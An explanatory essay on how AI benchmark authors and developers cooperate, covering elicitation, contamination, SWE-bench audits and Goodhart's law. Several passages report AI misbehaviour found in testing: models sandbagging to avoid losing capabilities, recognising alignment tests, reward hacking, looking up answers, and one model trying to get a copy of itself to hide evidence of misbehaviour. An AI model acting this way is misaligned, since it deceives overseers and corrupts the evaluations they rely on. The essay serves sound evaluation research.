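# Should benchmark authors work with the developers they test? Objectivity, gaming and independent measurement in AI evaluation

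## How do benchmark authors and AI developers work together, and why does it matter?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Some benchmarks are exams. Others require a model to repair software, break into a practice computer network or respond to a user in distress. Evaluation authors design benchmarks or run the tests, and those who run the tests are also called evaluators. They work at universities, non-profit groups, government institutes, start-ups and AI companies. Developers are the organisations that train the models.

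Evaluation authors and developers often depend on each other. A developer may give an evaluator free access to a model, a chance to test a new model before its release, technical advice, funding or space in its own offices. This help can improve a measurement, because the developer knows the model best and controls access to it. It can also bias the result or give outsiders reason to suspect bias.

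### From a question to a score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from over a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles. The organisers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, attracted contributors with a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. Contributors submitted each question with its answer, a full explanation, and their name and affiliation. The organisers tested every question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. About 13,000 questions remained from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and a second round of review determined the final selection. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others back as a held-out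 set, which developers do not get and so cannot use to train or tune models. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones, publication has probably inflated its score.

To score a model, the organisers sent it each question with a standard instruction to reason, give a final answer and state its confidence. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared the answer with the correct one and allowed for harmless differences, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly, so the hummingbird question is worth 0.04 percentage points. In early 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low partly because the organisers had deliberately removed questions that models of the day could answer, and newer models score much higher. Using o3-mini as the scorer meant that an OpenAI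 model marked its own answers and those of rival developers' models. Short, closed answers leave little room for favouritism, but it is hard to test AI without using some developer's product.

A task with many steps needs more apparatus than an exam does. The model attempts it through a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never finishes it in a simpler one. Performance also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model is allowed to use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raised the limit in a cyberattack exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still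 climbing. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its best performance. If elicitation is weak, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Scores on simple tests can also differ between evaluators, even when nobody cheats. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, separates the choices in setting up a test from the choices in accessing the model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it rates two of these choices as high-impact, the scaffold (roughly, the harness) and the company that serves the model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't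 report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

Other problems affect what a score measures. Contamination occurs when test items, their answers or close variants reach a model through its training data or a search during the test. Overfitting is doing well on particular items but less well on new ones of the same kind. In reward hacking, a model gets credit through a flaw in the task or scorer instead of by doing the task. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. Gaming is the general term for raising a score without improving the ability behind it, intentionally or not. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

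### Who relies on the scores

Buyers cannot easily judge an AI model's abilities before they use it, so they rely on benchmark scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe investors doing much the same, funding developers whose models score highly and so giving developers more reason to optimise for the benchmark. The researchers drew up this account of the market for a simulation and did not measure how investors behave.

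*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence, though on a small scale, from interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Academic researchers generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of progress. People in product and policy jobs often found them inadequate for real decisions, and some built internal tests. Benchmark scores could stop a deployment if they were low, but they could not guarantee one.

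Developers' safety teams use test results to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Staff test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments also have an interest in testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

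### Which benchmarks developers advertise

Much of the public record of AI progress consists of scores in product announcements, where developers choose which results to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identified 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in a single release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two announcements will often find few scores in common.

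Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that a developer made, alone or with others, and then used to report its own model's score. More than half of the 36 date from 2025. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one; for benchmarks published in 2025, the figures are 49.3% and 33.0%. "Industry" covers any company, so these shares do not measure ties to the developer under test or show that any scores were wrong.

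Flaws in a benchmark seem to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the exam came after that report. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, but the study left out model cards, the technical documents where developers usually report safety tests. The gap is therefore in what developers advertise and may not extend to what they test.

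### Eight forms of collaboration

The forms below run roughly from the most distant to the closest.

1. Testing a public model: the evaluator buys the service like any customer, and the developer receives a score it did not ask for. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organisation, puts every widely available model through a common set of tests, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).
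2. Free usage credits: the developer waives the bill for running its model, and the evaluator supplies research on it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count credits as only partial control over a test's resources, because the provider can withdraw them.
3. Pre-release access: the developer opens a model that the public cannot yet use, and the evaluator reports findings while there is time to act on them. Access ranges from questions and answers alone (black-box) to the model's internal workings (white-box).
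4. Technical advice: the developer explains how to get the best out of the model, and the evaluator may criticise the developer's own methods in return. OpenAI changed how it estimated the worst-case misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, after outside assessors had reviewed the procedure.
5. Sharing test items: the evaluator shows the developer some questions, and the developer can point out faulty ones (or tune a model to them). Items also travel the other way, as when OpenAI gave UK AISI harmful requests with which to test the safeguards of GPT‑5.5.
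6. Commissioning a benchmark: the developer pays for a new test, and the evaluation author builds it, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.
7. Paying for an evaluation: the developer pays a fee, and the evaluator delivers a report on a particular model.
8. Working inside the company: the developer opens internal models, records and staff to an embedded evaluator, who gives an outside judgement of its risks and how it handles them.

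These forms often occur together, and their order does not rank them by independence. A paid evaluator who can publish freely may be more independent than an unpaid one whose report needs the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers payment or credits to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. Contract excerpts in the same post require assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a right of approval formally gives the developer some editorial control, which is the right to decide what a report says and whether it appears.

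An evaluator who keeps a distance from the developer can still have a conflict of interest, which is any tie of money, employment or dependence that could bias the evaluator or reasonably seem to. *IBIB* (2026), a ranking of eleven business AI systems, is a good example of arm's-length testing. Iterate.ai, which employs its authors, paid the whole $245.99 cost of running the systems and took no credits or early access from any vendor. But Iterate.ai also sells AI systems to businesses, and several of the ranked systems come from its competitors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

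### What each side stands to gain

A good score helps a developer attract sales and investment, and it is more credible if an outsider produced it. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental-health chatbots, warns that when a benchmark is released together with a new model, the model may rank first because its developer had the test during training. Developers also have less self-serving reasons to work with outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming internal results, checking them with different methods, and gaining extra expertise or staff. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits British and American government testers with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

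Working closely with evaluators also has drawbacks for the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks of trade secrets, demands on staff time and delays to a release. It also notes that UK AISI and Apollo Research, an outside safety evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

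Evaluation authors want access, funding and a benchmark that developers adopt. They also need a reputation for honesty, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of the work. This need conflicts with their wish to be invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. Adan and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid results that might jeopardize future access.

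The central difficulty is that developers hold much of the access, money and expertise that a good test needs, but also gain from a flattering result. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and have the means to keep going over time. Cutting ties with developers is therefore not enough by itself, because evaluators who accept nothing from anyone may be free to publish but have very little to report.

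The bias can also run in either direction. A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, but on a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, a low score spares it extra safeguards and perhaps a delay. A poor harness or a small budget will produce a low score without anyone falsifying anything. Evaluators can be biased too, and one who is convinced that AI is dangerous may be too quick to accept an alarming result. How much to trust a developer's help therefore depends on the test. Advice that raises a coding score serves the developer's interest, so evaluators should check that rival models got equal care. Advice that raises a dangerous-capability score is easier to take at face value because it runs against that interest.

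## What does a measurement gain from the developer's help?

A capable model looks weak in a poor set-up, so the developer's most obvious contribution is advice on eliciting the model's abilities. The developer can also let evaluators read the model's reasoning, pay for tasks that only experts can write, and assign engineers to fix faulty tasks. Evaluators can supply some of this help themselves, so the rest is worth more to them.

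### Getting the model's best performance

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To show that a model can do a certain kind of task (strong elicitation), the evaluator should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably choose, including tools and budget. To show that one model beats another (controlled comparison), the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and run all models in one shared harness, or in a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To show that a model's protections against misuse hold up (safeguard robustness), the evaluator needs the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount on a stated budget. A score from one set-up may not support another claim. For example, a shared harness can be fair to every model but lack a feature that one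 of them needs to do its best.

Compaction is one such feature. It replaces the older parts of a long task's record with a summary once the record grows too long for the model to handle at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model.

The token budget can matter even more. UK AISI's gain of up to 59% from a tenfold larger budget is a best case, but models cannot complete some tasks on a small one. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, one of the institute's cyber ranges, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On narrower cyber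 tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, using the same plain harness. They raised the token limits, switched on compaction and let the models submit answers repeatedly, none of which required confidential information from a developer. The table gives the average gain over results at the budget evaluators usually allow.

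| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

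The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half the runs, the models also learned whether each submission was correct, which a real user would seldom be able to tell them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Even so, the evaluators got these results with more compute and a generic method.

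The research organisation METR (2026) tested more directly whether a developer's own harness is better. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then compared the time horizons with those from its own general-purpose harnesses. Neither company's product did significantly better. When METR resampled its data to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering the user more help, although METR's tasks run without a user, perhaps because people mostly use Codex interactively. Both models have since been superseded, and the harness has made a difference in other tests. OpenAI cites the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, where switching to Claude Code changed both the score and the cost.

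Advice on elicitation is therefore most valuable when a model requires an unusual setup and evaluators have little time to discover it. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could not have tried many harnesses.

The advice also shapes the test. OpenAI now asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because users are likely to rely on that interface. This takes some of the evaluators' time and budget, and builds OpenAI's view of normal use into the measurement. It should do little harm if evaluators also use their own harness and publish both results. The playbook's suggestion that Codex CLI, an open-source program, could be the shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents is riskier. OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, as METR points out, so a rival's model might score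 lower in it for reasons unrelated to ability. METR did not run rival models in Codex, so its test doesn't show how large that disadvantage is.

Testing safeguards creates a different kind of dependence on the developer. UK AISI used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. After six hours of expert work, it had an attack that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it provided had a configuration problem, according to its GPT-5.5 system card (a technical document about the model), so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Cooperation exposed the weakness, but the institute still needed a correctly configured version from OpenAI to check the repair.

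### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers decide whether outside evaluators may read it. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access since GPT-5, and Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 illustrates what evaluators can learn from the traces.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading it to understand that a high score might cause its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and it got everything right on two other sandbagging tests. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes how the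 earlier GPT-5 had underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

The traces made GPT-5.5's result less reassuring. In 52% of the samples where the model had an incentive to underperform, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, compared with 0% of similar samples without the incentive. In some traces, the model called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". A model that recognises a test of honesty may answer honestly for that reason, so the high score doesn't show how it would act if it didn't suspect a test. Evaluators who saw only the answers would have reported a pass without this caveat. The 52% applies to one task; across all of Apollo's tests, the figure was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

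*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from traces. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading them a primary method for detecting evaluation awareness and notes that developers grant access voluntarily. Records of a model's work can also expose reward hacking, which led METR to cut one estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half. Evaluators can improve elicitation themselves by buying more tokens or writing a better harness, but they cannot reconstruct a trace that the developer withholds. Access to traces is therefore a stronger argument for collaboration than advice on elicitation.

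But traces can mislead, because a model may learn to conceal its intentions if training penalises what it writes in them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI refrained from such training and shared information about internal incidents. In some of these, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

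Apollo saw a similar ambiguity in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, which could mean that it was less aware of the test or that its awareness was less visible. Full access does not always settle the question. Researchers at OpenAI struggled to tell whether one of their own experimental models thought it was in a test, because it reasoned so elaborately about how its behaviour might be judged.

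Evaluators may also have to accept conditions in exchange for confidential material. METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report. METR judged that further development of the model would pose low risk, based partly on reasoning traces and partly on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation. Evaluators cannot confirm such statements by running the model, which is one argument for letting them work on site.

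### Paying for difficult tasks

Hard tasks are expensive because the people who can write them charge a lot. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) estimates the cost of a hypothetical coding benchmark of 1,000 tasks. If each task takes a software engineer 60 hours at $250 an hour, the set costs $15 million. Tasks also become too easy as models improve, and replacing a third of them each year would cost another $5 million.

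Heiner speaks for Surge, a data company that advertises that it pays for expert work, so he has a reason to emphasise the expense. The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam was a thirtieth of his estimate, although that exam needs only short answers and did not rely on money alone to attract contributors. Cheaper methods have their own problems, since public material brings contamination, small sets of tasks give noisy scores, and tasks written by AI may not test anything beyond what current models can do.

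Running a difficult test is much cheaper than building one. UK AISI and the security company Irregular ran their private cyber tasks with large token budgets, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the institute's average cost as about $10 per attempt, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per model. The larger budget also changed the result, since about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Free usage credits help an evaluator who tests many models, but funding to build the test helps more.

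Developers also have material that nobody else can buy. OpenAI built one test from 41 bugs that had come up in its research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%. The test measures a model's usefulness in AI research more directly than invented puzzles would, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of the tasks and the scoring.

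A developer that pays for a benchmark may want something in return. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and a dispute followed over the company's access to the problems.

### Repairing and retiring SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, shows how much a developer can improve a test and how long serious faults can remain in it. The benchmark uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the human fix. It must edit the code to pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking anything that already worked. The model does not see the tests.

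OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act autonomously, a risk covered by its safety policy. But some tasks were almost impossible. One task was to fix a setting that the scikit-learn software library ignored. To pass, a model had to produce a warning with the exact wording used in a discussion it could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the repair, which the company carried out with the benchmark's authors. They recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers examined each task independently, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified, along with the reviewers' labels. The collaborators also worked on a more reliable harness.

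GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. A developer that doubles its own model's score by discarding tasks invites suspicion, so OpenAI checked whether it had just made the test easier. It grouped tasks by how long a human would need to solve them and found that scores had risen within the groups, as you would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI had also chosen tasks for review at random, not by looking for its own model's failures, and the repair could benefit its rivals too.

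Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for the decision.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details that the task never specified. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the description. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

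OpenAI drew the sample from its own model's failures, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could honestly solve any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. The audit was also much better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. A faulty test that accepts a wrong solution makes a model look successful, so it is unlikely to turn up among tasks that a model keeps failing.

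The evidence of contamination partly filled this gap. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, edit_only, that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's later history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Outsiders could do much of this questioning too, and Heiner reports that Surge got one of Anthropic's Opus models to complete a task description from its opening words.

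OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI did another audit. An automated procedure flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 249, about a third of the total. By then Artificial Analysis no longer counted the test in its rankings, The Decoder reports, because it had caught some models looking up the fixes in the projects' records of past changes. The faulty tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues gained so little on SWE-Bench Pro from a larger token budget, since extra tokens rarely help when a test rejects correct answers.

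OpenAI's engineers and reviewers inspected SWE-bench thoroughly, and publishing the results let others examine their work. But OpenAI was also competing on the benchmark, and it chose when to look for faults and which tasks to check. The first replacement it recommended lasted about five months. Other evaluators had good reason to make their own checks. Epoch AI, for example, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

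### Deciding who should build a test

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose a way to decide when a developer's conflict of interest is tolerable. They consider four arrangements: a government institute builds the test alone, it builds the test with contracted experts, outside groups build it with grants, or the developer builds it.

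The memo's summary mentions nine criteria, but the text lists eight. Four concern the risk under test: the expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the builder has an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much model access it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that it works.

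Thurnherr and colleagues apply these criteria in two steps. Decision-makers first identify who can build the test, then choose among the candidates by speed and independence. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they ask whether a public body could detect a defective test and how long that would take. Thurnherr and colleagues favour government institutes for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For testing whether a model makes unclassified biological knowledge more useful to an attacker, they suggest funding several outside groups. Governments might also require developers to build tests of this second kind, as long as others can verify them.

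By these standards, OpenAI was a defensible choice to build SWE-bench Verified, because it had the expertise and money and let outsiders inspect the result. (Chan Jun Shern, one of the memo's co-authors, had helped build it at OpenAI.) But models can more easily absorb public tasks in training, so the openness that lets outsiders check a developer's work can shorten the time the test stays useful.

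Evaluators also need to consider whether they can verify the other kinds of help. Advice about a harness is fairly safe to accept, because the evaluator can run the model with and without the suggested changes and publish both scores. Reasoning traces are harder to check, because the evaluator depends on the developer both to provide them and to explain honestly how training may have shaped them.

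## How can a score rise when the ability has not?

A developer that helps with a test often learns something about it, such as the items, their solutions, the kind of task or how the scorer works. Each kind of knowledge can inflate the score in a different way, although a developer can learn much of this on its own from a public benchmark.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They start with a goal and a proxy that stands in for it. For a benchmark, the goal is ability and the proxy is the score.

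The regressional variant is the simplest. A score is ability plus some error, so picking the highest scores also favors lucky errors. Suppose models' abilities average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points (roughly right for 250 questions). If both are normally distributed, ability accounts for 16/25 of the variance in scores (4² out of 4² + 3²). The best estimate of a model's ability is therefore only 16/25 of the way from the average to its score. A model that scores 75% probably has an ability of about 69.6%, even though nobody did anything wrong. The problem grows if a developer tests many private versions and publishes the best result.

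The damage depends on how large the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild damage, because a higher score still indicates more ability. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in ability, a higher score can indicate less ability among the top scorers. Memorisation could produce such errors, since a model trained on the answers may gain tens of points, while ordinary luck adds two or three.

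In the extremal variant, the score reaches a range where its old relationship with ability no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Benchmarks also have a limited range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a rise from 20 hours to 40 would be weak evidence that ability had doubled.

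In the causal variant, someone changes something that affects the score but not the ability. A teacher who drills pupils in general exam technique may raise their marks on two tests and weaken the connection between the tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to reward length. Another model trained to score well with it will then write longer answers that are no better. A benchmark with an AI judge could also reward length in this way.

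The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The benchmark equivalent is a developer who pursues a high rank for its own sake. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the scores taken together did not describe any single model.

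*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law wasn't about the regressional variant. The second objection matters for benchmarks. Random error inflates the top score even if developers ignore the test. More questions or a second run will reduce this inflation, but neither helps if the developer has trained on the questions.

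### Training on the test items

To train on the test, a developer needs the items and preferably the answers. It has both for most public benchmarks, sometimes without knowing it, because much training data comes from the web. Collaboration makes a difference when the evaluation author shares private items with the developer.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a private set of problems closely matched to GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A model that had learned the public problems but not the arithmetic should do worse on the private ones.

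This only works if the twin is equally difficult. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a quality audit, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because larger numbers are harder for models. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

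Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, and several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

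Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' good results. Their developers might have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models might reason well enough that having seen the problems made little difference. They favoured the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. This is only modest reassurance about harder tests, because memorised answers could raise a score much more on a test that a model mostly fails than on GSM8K, where the best models already scored above 95%.

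OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found contamination in leading models, but it didn't measure how many points each model gained from it. A twin test like GSM1k measures the gain more directly, though it requires writing a second benchmark.

### Training on close imitations

A developer can also inflate a score without training on a test item. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test problems, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have seen. Models more likely to generate the problems tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, was relatively unlikely to generate them. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the correct reasoning without the problems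 themselves. In contrast, the Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

To make imitations, a developer needs to know what kinds of problems the test contains and how hard they are, and a few examples may be enough to show this. The annotators who wrote GSM1k saw three GSM8K problems at a time and produced problems almost indistinguishable from the originals. A developer could commission training problems in the same way. An evaluation author who shares ten sample questions from a private test may therefore reveal more than those ten questions, especially if only one developer gets them.

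Branford and Kraft cite a similar suspicion about SWE-bench, that developers choose training examples closely resembling the test tasks. This is hard to check from outside because developers rarely publish their training data.

Developers can do some of the checking themselves, usually by searching for long runs of words that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies reward hacking by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, summarises earlier research showing that paraphrased items escape this search. Datasets derived from a benchmark can escape it too. Information about a test can also leak without anyone copying its data, when a developer repeatedly submits models to the same hidden set and adjusts them to the results.

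*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. They looked for exact matches, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning in different words. They used the full text of the instructions so that they would not miss a shared requirement buried in a long task.

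A check like this can find copies and paraphrases, but it cannot determine how similar a new training task is allowed to be to a test task, and there is no obvious limit. A developer that wants its model to work well on the command line should train it on command-line tasks. Training on the whole range of such work teaches the model something useful, but training only on the kinds of task in the benchmark will raise its score faster than its ability.

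### Preparing for the test's format

Even general preparation can distort a comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer data early in training, or try several mixes of data and choose the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers do not consider this malpractice.

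They tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet turned into chatbots, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They chose models whose size and amount of training data were public, so that they could estimate how much computation had gone into each one. They then divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report this kind of preparation, and fitted the equation

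accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the amount of computation at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage after accounting for computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

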